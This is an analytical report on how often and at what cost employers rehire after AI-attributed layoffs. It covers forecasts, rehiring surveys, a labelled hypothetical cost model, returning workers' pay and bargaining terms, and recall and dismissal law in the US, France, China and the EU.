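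Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. The evidence it has published for this comes mainly from conversations with clients. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly calls from companies whose chief executive has announced that AI will replace 20% of the staff. When Forrester asks these companies whether they have a mature AI application ready to do the work, they say no nine times out of ten.

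These companies are an unusual group, because a company whose software already works has less reason to ask Forrester how to replace its staff. However, Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US* (2026) applies the nine-in-ten figure to all companies announcing AI layoffs. J.P. Gownder, the Forrester analyst interviewed there, said that building a working replacement takes 18 to 24 months, "if it works at all". His estimate partly supports the forecast, because someone has to do the work in the meantime.

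The offshore part of the forecast also rests on what Gownder has seen among clients. He described companies that dismiss people because of AI and then hire "a team in India" three weeks later because labour is cheaper there. Three weeks is hardly long enough for a company to find out that its software doesn't work, so such a case is a transfer of jobs abroad with AI as the public explanation, and the dismissed workers have no prospect of being rehired. How often this happens is unknown.

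Forrester has explained how it estimated that AI and automation will eliminate 6% of American jobs by 2030. Its analysts took official data on the skills and tasks in more than 800 occupations and judged how much of each AI could do. Forrester has published no similar explanation for the claim that employers will reverse half of the layoffs made for AI.

Later accounts nevertheless state the claim more strongly. Forrester's later press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, changed "half" to "over half" and said the predictions "reveal" this, a word normally used for findings. Stan's headline then said that employers "are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced" and paying them less. The article's evidence was Forrester's forecast, which is about jobs, not the people who held them.

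The Gartner and Forrester forecasts are unlikely to both be right as worded. If employers restore half of the jobs and rehire 30% of the people they laid off, about 60% of the restored jobs would go to former employees. Few of those jobs could be offshore, so under Forrester's forecast most would have to be domestic jobs at lower wages, but Gartner expects rehiring often to cost more. The forecasts do have different deadlines, and recruiting fees could raise an employer's costs even if the rehired worker accepts a lower salary.

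Neither forecast seems to account for how fast AI is improving. Gartner's forecast runs to 2029, which leaves more time for employers to rehire, but also for the software to become able to do the laid-off workers' jobs.

### The likely range for companies, jobs and people

The surveys suggest that roughly 25% to 40% of employers that attributed job cuts to AI later refilled at least some of the same or similar roles, for any reason, including rising demand. Careerminds' figure of 68% is possible, but no other survey supports it.

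The range is much lower as a share of all employers. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14% reported an AI headcount cut, which would mean that about 4% to 6% of employers cut and then refilled roles. Using Orgvue's 39% instead gives 10% to 16%. McKinsey asked only about total headcount, so the true share could easily lie between the two estimates.

The best estimate is that employers have refilled 9% to 20% of the jobs they cut for AI. It combines the finding that about a third of employers refill any roles with Careerminds' figures for how many they refill. If Careerminds' figures apply to every employer that made AI layoffs, as its report states, the share could be as high as 60%. Forrester's figure of half is within that wider range, but it would require most employers to refill roles, and three of the four surveys found that most had not.

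The best guess for the share of laid-off people who are rehired is close to Visier's 5%, and anything from 2% to 10% is plausible. The estimate for jobs leads to the same range, assuming former staff get between a quarter and a half of the refilled jobs. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, and 2% to 10% of that is about 4,000 to 21,000 people. Many of those layoffs are only a few months old, so some of the people who will eventually be rehired have not been yet.

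## What a reversal costs the employer

An employer that cuts jobs for AI and later refills half of them can still save money overall. It saves wages while the jobs are empty and keeps saving on the jobs it never refills. Its costs, roughly in the order they arise, are severance, the AI system and the people who supervise it, poorer service, recruitment, retraining and any extra pay for returning workers.

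The first cost of a reversal is severance. Orgvue estimates that companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save through layoffs, counting severance, unemployment insurance and other easily overlooked costs, according to Axios. If that were typical, most layoffs would lose money, and it is hard to believe that so many finance departments have missed this. The ratio also depends on how long the savings are counted. A $15,000 severance payment to someone who earned $60,000 a year uses up the first three months of salary savings, but only an eighth of the savings over two years.

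TechSpot's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees* says that spending on hardware, data systems and security for AI often exceeds early projections. People who can run these systems are expensive too. In June, Gartner (2026) put pay for AI-related roles at up to three to four times that of the average worker, and warned that the skills may stay useful for as little as two to five years. In the Careerminds survey, 54.6% of personnel professionals said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected.

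Poorer service is the hardest cost to measure because customers who leave rarely say why. Careerminds found that 21.4% of organisations had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems, while 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. These percentages don't measure the financial loss, which can be large where mistakes are expensive, as Ford's warranty savings suggest.

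Recruitment costs less if the employer can call back the person it laid off. In the economic model in *Recall and Unemployment* (Fujita and Moscarini, 2013), a recall costs the employer nothing, but the employer can no longer recall a worker who has accepted another job. Fujita and Moscarini found that more than 40% of people who become unemployed go back to their last employer. That figure includes temporary layoffs, in which both sides expect a return, so Visier's 5.3% is a better guide to AI layoffs.

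Many of the people an employer wants back will already have new jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, about 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

Retraining a former employee should also cost less than training a new hire. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Benefits and Risks of Rehiring a Boomerang Employee* says that returners have much less to learn than new hires, even in a different role, because they already know how the company works. Like everyone else, they still have to learn the new AI system.

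### A worked example

The net saving over a period of *T* years is:

*N* × (*w* × *T* − *s*) − *A* × *T* − *R* × (*v* × (*T* − *d*) + *h*) − *L*

Here *N* is the number of jobs cut, *w* the yearly pay for each and *s* the severance per person. *A* is the yearly cost of the AI system, including supervision. *R* is the number of jobs refilled, *v* their new yearly pay, *d* the number of years they stood empty, and *h* the cost of hiring and retraining each person. *L* is the loss from poorer service.

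Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs and service doesn't suffer at first. Six months later, it refills half of the jobs at 20% higher pay. All the numbers are invented.

| Item over two years | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay saved | 100 × $60,000 × 2 | $12.0 million |
| Severance | 100 × $15,000 | −$1.5 million |
| AI system | $1.2 million × 2 | −$2.4 million |
| **Saving if no jobs are refilled** | | **$8.1 million** |
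| Pay for refilled jobs | 50 × $72,000 × 1.5 | −$5.4 million |
| Hiring and retraining | 50 × $12,000 | −$0.6 million |
| **Saving if half are refilled** | | **$2.1 million** |

Each refilled job costs $120,000 over the remaining 18 months, so the company loses its entire saving if it refills about 68 of the 100 jobs. It would have to refill about 95 to spend $1.27 for every $1 of pay saved, as in Orgvue's estimate.

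The company saved $2.1 million even though half of the cut was a mistake. It would have saved $750,000 more by cutting only the 50 jobs it never needed to refill. Each of the other 50 saved $30,000 in pay while it was empty, but then cost $15,000 in severance, $12,000 in hiring and $18,000 in extra pay, for a net loss of $15,000 per job. A finance director who looks only at the total will miss this loss.

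The result changes again if service gets worse. The next table assumes that lost customers and overtime cost the company a fixed amount each month until it refills half the jobs. If it refills none, the losses continue for the full two years.

| Monthly loss from poorer service | Saving if no jobs are refilled | Saving if half are refilled after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.1 million | $2.1 million |
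| $150,000 | $4.5 million | $1.2 million |
| $400,000 | −$1.5 million | −$0.3 million |

If poor service loses the company $400,000 a month, the cut loses $1.5 million without rehiring and $0.3 million with it. Rehiring is then the better decision, even though an outsider might take it as proof of failure. At $150,000 a month, the company would do better to accept the poor service, at least for these two years. Rehiring half the staff pays for itself once the monthly loss passes about $333,000, assuming that it fully restores the service.

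Rehiring is a poor indicator of whether an employer lost money. In May, Gartner (2026) concluded from its survey on automation that layoffs may free up money in the budget but do not deliver returns.

Careerminds asked employers whether bringing roles back had cost more than the cuts saved. 30.9% said it had, 42.4% said they had broken even, and 26.7% said they had come out ahead. The heading above these figures gives the share of organisations that found the redundancies "cost more than they saved" as 75%, more than double the actual 30.9%. The 42.4% is also suspiciously high, since the company in the worked example ends up within $500,000 of breaking even only if it refills between 64 and 71 jobs. Many of the personnel managers who chose "broke even" probably didn't know whether their company had saved or lost money.

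### How well rehired staff perform

Returning employees performed slightly better than new hires in one large study and no better in another. *In with the Old* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) compared the annual ratings of 2,053 returners and 10,858 new hires at a large health care company over eight years. The returners' ratings were 9% of a standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles.

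The returners' advantage seems to come from knowing the company. Before they left, they had received slightly lower ratings than colleagues in the same jobs, so the company had not simply picked its best former staff. The advantage was larger in jobs that need a lot of cooperation or administrative coordination. It did not vary with how much a job involved dealing with outside customers, so employers may gain less from recalling staff who work mostly with customers.

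Returning workers who were laid off may not outperform new hires. Keller and colleagues had earlier records for 509 of the returners, of whom 53% had left in job cuts or when the company sold a business. After returning, those who had left voluntarily performed 0.29 of a standard deviation better than those who had not. Combining this gap with the returners' average advantage over new hires suggests that the voluntary leavers did about a quarter of a standard deviation better than new hires and the others did about the same. This estimate is rough because it mixes two separate comparisons.

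A quick recall could turn out better than these averages. The 509 returners had been away for 2.8 years on average, and only 6% went back to their old manager. Those who did performed about a third of a standard deviation better than the other returners. Someone called back after six months will often have the same manager and will have forgotten less. According to Bocconi University's summary of research by Thorsten Grohsjean, Gina Dokko and Philip Yang, the longer a person has been away, the more the return resembles a new hire. The university also warns that cooperation will decline if colleagues feel sidelined or threatened, which seems a real risk in a team that has just been through a layoff.

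*Welcome Back* (Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) found no lasting benefit from rehiring among 1,318 rehired trainee managers at an American retail chain. The rehires performed about as well as other outside hires in their first year and 4% worse by their third, although only 152 of them had a third-year rating. They were also about twice as likely to leave, after allowing for performance and time in the job. If a rehired worker leaves again, the employer has to pay the hiring cost a second time.

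However, about 95% of these managers had originally left by choice, and people who have resigned once may be more willing to resign again. Workers laid off for AI did not choose to leave, so they may stay longer, or they may keep looking for a safer job. Neither study included people replaced by AI, so both are indirect evidence.

### Higher or lower pay on return

Gartner expects people to return at a higher cost, while Forrester expects the jobs to come back offshore or at lower wages. In September, Gartner (2026) explained that competition for scarce workers would raise the costs of recruitment, training and onboarding, but it did not say that returning workers would earn more. The two forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to.

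Rehiring a worker at lower pay can therefore cost the employer more than keeping her would have. If the company in the example refills a job at $54,000 instead of $60,000, it saves $9,000 in pay over the remaining 18 months but spends $12,000 on hiring, on top of the severance.

The jobs in Forrester's forecast may not go back to the people who lost them. Stan concludes that in that case the worker, not the employer, bears the cost of the reversal. That is mostly right about wages, but the employer has still paid for the severance and the software.

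The best pay data on people rehired after a layoff comes from Visier. Rehired workers returned on 5% more pay, while colleagues who had stayed got a 2% rise. Visier presents this as a "$19M mistake" for the finance industry, based on about 6,000 returning workers with an average salary of $100,000, but that is only about $3,000 a year for each worker. Some of the rise may reflect who gets rehired, since managers and high performers return more often than others.

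Returning employees got much larger pay rises during the hiring boom of 2022, when millions of Americans were resigning each month. Fortune (2022) reported from earlier Visier data that returning employees earned 25% more on average. Business Insider put the rises at up to 28% in the first four months of that year, compared with an average of 10% for people changing jobs. Those figures cover returning employees in general. Someone who resigned for a better offer can use it to bargain, but a person laid off six months ago may have no other offer.

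Dayforce, which sells payroll software, found that employees who had left within their first year and stayed away for three years came back on only 4% more than their original salary, which was less than inflation. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon University's *Boomerang Performance Is on Par With Internal Employees* (2021) reports that returners at an American professional services firm earned significantly more than similar colleagues who had never left, without performing better. These returners had left on good terms, often for a more lucrative offer.

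Higher pay is most likely where few people can do the work and the employer needs them quickly. An engineer who knows why an old design failed, or a claims handler who can settle disputes that the manual doesn't cover, can ask for more, especially if they would have to leave a new job. Licensing rules or the need to be on site may also keep the work in the country.

Lower pay is more likely for routine, well-documented work that people can do from anywhere, such as answering simple customer enquiries. The employer doesn't need the same person back, and if many others are looking for work, it doesn't need to match the old salary. A new job title, which Gartner expects in customer service, also makes it easier to raise or lower the pay.

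What laid-off workers can earn elsewhere limits how little an employer can offer to rehire them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that among long-serving Americans who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones by January 2024, 62% earned at least as much as before. Most of them would have had little reason to return for less. The other 38% had taken a pay cut, and their old employer could have rehired some of them at their previous salary.

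The pay level makes a large difference to the worked example. With half the jobs refilled after six months and no loss from poorer service, the results are:

| Yearly pay for a refilled job | Saving over two years | Jobs refilled before the saving vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| $72,000 (20% more) | $2.1 million | 68 |
| $63,000 (5% more, as in Visier's data) | $2.8 million | 77 |
| $48,000 (20% less) | $3.9 million | 97 |
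| $20,000 (an invented offshore rate) | $6.0 million | More than 100 |

At the offshore rate, the company could refill all 100 jobs and still save $3.9 million. Without the software, it would have saved $2.4 million more. An employer in this position could report that its AI layoff was profitable, even though the entire saving came from moving the work to a cheaper country.

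## What returning workers can ask for and what the law gives them

An employer that asks a laid-off worker to come back has shown that it still needs the work done and thinks she can do it. That gives her some bargaining power. How much depends on what the employer would do if she refused and what other jobs she could get.

A laid-off claims handler can't tell from a job offer why her old insurer wants her back. In Robert Half's surveys, managers named rising demand as a reason for rehiring about as often as software that needed more checking than expected. An insurer whose sales have grown may need more claims handlers but not her in particular, while one whose chatbot keeps refusing valid claims may badly need someone who remembers the old disputes. She can ask who has done the work since she left, how many cases the software passes to people, and whether the insurer has advertised the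 job. Former colleagues may be more candid than the manager who calls her.

The job may also have grown while she was away. Deborah Bottineau of Robert Half told HRD that employers may be "recreating roles with broader or more strategic scope". If so, her old salary is the wrong starting point for discussing pay, and she should see the new job description first.

Her knowledge of the company is worth roughly what it would cost to teach someone else. Suppose the insurer would spend $12,000 to recruit and train a stranger, but only $4,000 to bring her back. It would save money by rehiring her if it paid her less than $8,000 extra in the first year. She loses that advantage if others have the same knowledge. The insurer in the earlier example laid off 23 handlers and later needed 14, so it could fill every post with former staff and turn nine away. She also has little to bargain with if a contractor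 abroad can do the work for a third of the salary.

### The American job market in late 2026

Job openings were rising in the fields where people have worried most about AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September, which pushed the openings rate to 4.6%, the highest since May 2024. Openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000, so a laid-off claims handler could find openings at other employers.

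An advertised job strengthens a returning worker's position only if she could get it. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and the share of workers who quit fell to 2.1%. People usually resign when they are confident of finding something better, so the low quit rate suggests that many are not.

November's figures were also mixed. Payrolls fell by 6,000, although economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) says it fell for the wrong reason, because about 178,000 people left the workforce. The economist Guy Berger (2026) disagrees in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, arguing that the labour force probably isn't shrinking yet. He expects the recovery to continue into early 2027.

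On either reading, layoffs and hiring are both rare. That favours a former employee who already has another job and can safely refuse an offer to return. Someone still out of work who refuses may wait a long time for a second offer.

Rainey reports that hourly wages had risen 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. A worker who lost a $60,000 job a year ago therefore needs about $62,200 to match its buying power, so an offer of her old salary is a small pay cut after inflation.

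### The terms AP's experts suggest

In the AP story, Brooks Holtom, the Georgetown management professor, suggested that returning workers ask for a commitment such as a one-year renewable contract, with a buyout clause in case the employer ends the job sooner.

A buyout clause is a real improvement for an American worker. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the reason isn't an illegal one such as race. With a buyout clause, the employer has to pay the worker if it dismisses her. If the buyout equals her salary for the rest of the year, an employer that dismisses her from a $60,000 job after three months owes her $45,000.

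But the protection shrinks every month. After nine months the same clause is worth $15,000, and after twelve it is worth nothing, because the employer can decline to renew. A worker who signed in December 2026 would be covered if the employer only needed her as a stopgap for a few months, but not if a better model replaced her in 2028. She could ask for several months' notice of non-renewal, or for a fixed payment if the employer doesn't renew.

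A returning worker needs the contract to specify when the employer can dismiss her without a payout. Otherwise the employer could claim that it was dismissing her for poor performance when it was really replacing her with AI again. She should also check that the contract makes her an employee, since independent contractors usually don't get health insurance or paid leave.

Holtom's suggestion of a one-year contract could leave a returning worker worse off in countries where permanent staff have strong legal protection. A French worker who had an open-ended contract before she was laid off would give up security if she came back on a one-year contract.

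Holtom also suggests redefining the job so that the worker checks what the AI produces. For example, a retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements. Holtom thinks this could justify a higher title and perhaps a raise. The suggestion fits what employers say they want, since Bottineau told HRD that successful hiring focuses on people who can validate the software's output.

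There may be few such jobs, however. The invented enquiry desk needed 11 people, and reviewing closed cases took 240 minutes a day, less than one full-time post. The other ten would answer the hard enquiries. Someone who becomes the "final line of defense", as Bussewitz puts it, may also get the blame for errors she had no time to catch. She should ask how many conversations she must review each day and whether she can overrule the chatbot. If the company uses her corrections to improve the software, her work may become less necessary, which is another reason to get the buyout clause.

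Lucy Beaumont of SHL says workers can also ask for training and for a clear idea of how they could advance. She says people considering a return already ask how AI might affect their chances of promotion. An encouraging answer is worth little unless it is specific, because American courts generally enforce definite terms in a signed contract but have trouble enforcing vague ones.

| What she asks for | A term she could enforce | Only a promise |
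|---|---|---|
| Security | Salary for the rest of the year if the employer ends the job early without cause | The company sees the role as long-term |
| A checking role | A written limit on daily reviews and the power to overrule the software | She will be central to the AI team |
| Training | A named course in paid hours by the end of June | There will be chances to learn |
| Promotion | A set raise on a set date if she meets written targets | There is a clear path upwards |
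| Past service | Her ten earlier years count towards leave and severance | It will be as if she never left |

Credit for past service, which Bussewitz's experts do not mention, can be worth a good deal in a second layoff. If an employer pays a week's severance for each year worked, someone with ten years' service who returns as a new employee and is laid off a year later could get one week's pay instead of eleven.

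American courts rarely order an employer to keep employing someone, so a worker who sues over an enforceable term and wins usually gets money rather than the job. If the claim is small, a lawyer may cost more than it is worth. But a manager who has to budget $45,000 for breaking a promise has a reason to keep it, even if no one sues.

### The unwritten obligations

Much of what a worker loses in a layoff was never in her contract. She may have stayed late for ten years believing that her employer would keep her on in return. Her manager may never have said so, and may have thought the company owed her only her salary. Organisational psychologists call beliefs about what each side owes the other the psychological contract. The worker and the employer can hold different versions of it, and no court will enforce either.

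Broken obligations of this kind seem to be common even without a layoff. In Robinson and Rousseau's 1994 survey of management graduates, *Violating the Psychological Contract*, more than half reported a broken obligation within two years, and those people trusted their employers less.

This is an association, and the causation may run partly the other way, since a person who already distrusts her employer will probably remember more broken promises. The graduates were also starting careers with good prospects. A 50-year-old bookkeeper might react more strongly to losing her job, or she might have expected less from the company.

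An employer that breaks its commitments may get less from its staff. *Changing Obligations and the Psychological Contract* (Robinson, Kraatz and Rousseau, 1994) followed business school alumni through their first two years in a job. Over that time, the alumni came to feel that they owed their employers less and that their employers owed them more. When an employer failed to keep its commitments, its staff also felt less bound by some of their own obligations. Later studies listed in *Psychological contract*, a set of lecture slides, linked violations to more absence and less voluntary effort beyond the job description.

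An employer that rehires former staff often wants them back for voluntary work that no job description mentions, such as warning a colleague about a difficult customer. This is also the easiest work for a resentful worker to stop doing, because nobody can discipline her for it. The employer could pay extra for her knowledge and get only the listed tasks. In the health care company's records, returners who had not left by choice performed worse than those who had, which fits this concern, though there could be other reasons for the difference.

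Beaumont told Bussewitz that workers replaced by AI return without trust, which is "very, very difficult to build back". That is plausible, but none of these studies followed people who were laid off and then recalled, let alone people who had been replaced with software. Beaumont also said that many people don't want to return, which seems inconsistent with SHL's own survey, in which only 8% ruled it out. Perhaps many would rather not go back but would on the right terms.

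A written guarantee can replace some of the trust a returning worker has lost, because she no longer has to believe her manager about anything the contract covers. It can't do much for the rest, since no clause can make colleagues be frank with her about the next round of cuts. An employer could help by telling her honestly what the software does now and what the company expects it to do in a year, even if that is discouraging.

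### Whether a laid-off worker has a right to be called back

In the United States, a laid-off worker generally has no legal right to be rehired. An employer that laid off 20 accountants for AI and later needs 20 accountants can hire other people instead. The main exceptions are union contracts, many of which require the employer to offer vacancies first to laid-off members, usually in order of seniority and for a limited time. Some states and cities have also passed recall laws for particular industries. California's covered hotel, airport and building service workers who lost their jobs in the pandemic, so it doesn't apply to an accountant replaced by software.

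The WARN Act, the federal law on layoff notices, doesn't give workers a right to be recalled either. It requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, and the notice must say whether the employer expects it to be permanent. An employer that honestly expected a permanent cut does not break this law by rehiring five months later.

A worker who signed a severance agreement should read it again before answering the offer. She has usually given up the right to sue over the layoff, and learning that the software never worked probably won't restore it. Some agreements bar her from applying to the company again, in which case she needs a written waiver. Others make her repay part of the severance if she returns early. If she received 12 weeks' pay on a $60,000 salary and comes back after eight, repaying the other four would cost about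 $4,600. The employer wants her back, so she can reasonably ask it to drop the repayment.

Under the French Labour Code, a worker dismissed for economic reasons has priority for re-employment for one year after her contract ends, if she asks for it within that year. The employer must then tell her about any vacancy that suits her qualifications, even if the job has a new title. This priority would not normally cover a job at a separate company in Manila.

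A one-year rehiring priority is probably long enough to be useful, since most of the laid-off people in Visier's records who returned did so within ten months. But the minimum compensation if an employer ignores the priority is only one month's pay, and a large company may choose to pay that rather than make an awkward call to a former employee.

China has a weaker rule of the same kind. Under its Labour Contract Law, an employer that hires within six months of a mass layoff must notify the people it laid off and prefer them over equally suitable applicants. Going by Visier's figures, many workers return too late for this rule to cover them, and an employer can avoid it by waiting until the seventh month to hire.

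### Court rulings on dismissal for AI

In at least four cases published since December 2025, Chinese courts and arbitrators have ruled against employers that dismissed workers because AI had taken over their work.

Each dispute depends on the same article of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer dismiss a worker, with 30 days' notice or a month's extra pay, if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree to change it. According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, the change must in Beijing be something neither side could have foreseen and beyond the employer's normal control of its business, such as a forced relocation.

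| Where and when published | Worker | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, December 2025 | Map data collector | Switched to automated collection and closed the department |
| Hangzhou, April 2026 | Quality assurance supervisor | Offered a lower post, then dismissed him when he refused it |
| Guangzhou, June 2026 | Graphic designer | Abolished the post and discussed only severance |
| Yantai, November 2026 | Cashier | Introduced smart finance software and ruled out a transfer |

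In the Beijing case, the worker had collected map data by hand since 2009, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm. The arbitration panel found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk on to its staff.

The Hangzhou court applied the same reasoning to a worker named Zhou, who had checked the output of AI models until a model took over the checking. The company offered Zhou another job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court did not consider a 40% pay cut a reasonable reassignment. The court also found that the company's grounds for firing Zhou were not downsizing or operating difficulties, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, said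 the court had designated the ruling as one others can follow, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026).

The Guangzhou ruling matters most for employers that change their minds. The judge said replacement by AI has to be assessed case by case, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026). One test is whether the old job's functions have substantially and permanently disappeared, with no reasonable way to keep the worker through training or a transfer. The company said it had offered the designer, Wei, another design job. It couldn't prove this, and the judge took the claim as a sign that it still needed designers.

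By the same reasoning, an employer that refills a post a few months after abolishing it for AI would find it hard to argue that the work had gone for good, and the people it dismissed could use the rehiring as evidence. That may give Chinese employers another reason to bring workers back under a new title, though the new title in Wei's case did not help the company.

The Yantai court examined whether the software had caused the dismissal at all. Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a report from a local news site, says the company's documents showed only how it had decided to reorganise, not that the upgrade had made the cashier's post unnecessary. The company had also judged the cashier, Kang, unsuitable for other vacancies before discussing them, and its own union objected to the dismissal. American workers have no comparable way to make an employer prove that a layoff it blames on AI was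 really caused by AI.

The awards are modest. A worker who was unlawfully dismissed is owed twice the normal severance, so one who has already received severance gets roughly the same amount again. Wei received an extra 35,000 yuan, about $5,200, and Kang 78,000 yuan. Chinese law also allows a worker to ask for the job back, but Wei and Kang claimed money instead.

The Chinese state also lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously, according to Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). Many workers presumably accept the first payment and never go to arbitration.

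These rulings don't ban replacing people with AI. In both China and France, the employer's effort to keep the worker matters at least as much as the technology. Chinese law on mass layoffs permits cuts for major technological innovation if they are still necessary after the employer has tried changing people's contracts. French law accepts technological change as an economic ground for dismissal, but the employer must first try to retrain the worker and find her another post. The headline of *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*, from the small French site Le Recul, oversimplifies both laws by calling such dismissals illegal in China and valid in France.

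### Consultation before the cuts

Since 1975, European directives have also required employers planning collective redundancies to consult employee representatives before deciding, and to discuss ways of avoiding the redundancies. Stan wrote in August that consultation was "about to become an enforceable duty" in Europe, which makes the duty sound newer and more imminent than it is.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) revises the rules on European works councils. These councils represent employees of multinational companies, and management must inform and consult them about cross-border decisions. A company can have one if it has at least 1,000 employees in the EU, including at least 150 in each of two member states. An insurer that planned to replace claims handlers in France and Germany with one chatbot would have to consult its council. A French insurer with no staff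 abroad would have to follow only French law.

Under the revised rules, management must give the European works council a written, reasoned reply to its opinion before making the decision, and governments must provide for financial penalties. The council cannot veto the decision. The biggest change, according to Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the new European Works Council Directive* (2025), is the end of exemptions that had kept hundreds of multinationals outside the national works council laws for three decades. AK Europa's *European Works Councils Directive* notes that the directive sets a minimum standard, which national laws can exceed.

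Most of the new directive on European Works Councils will apply only from 2 January 2029. Some provisions start a year earlier, according to Carpentier's *New directive on European Works Councils*, and will let at least 100 employees or their representatives, in at least two countries, ask to amend an older agreement that doesn't meet the new requirements. The new rules come too late for workers laid off in 2026, and consultation wouldn't entitle them to a recall anyway.

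Consultation could still prevent some of the mistakes that lead to rehiring. Representatives can ask how many claims the software settled in its trial, how many of those came back, and who will handle the ones it can't settle. At Commonwealth Bank, a union disputed the call figures and got the redundancies withdrawn within weeks. If a works council asks such questions before the decision, managers can correct a bad forecast before the staff leave.
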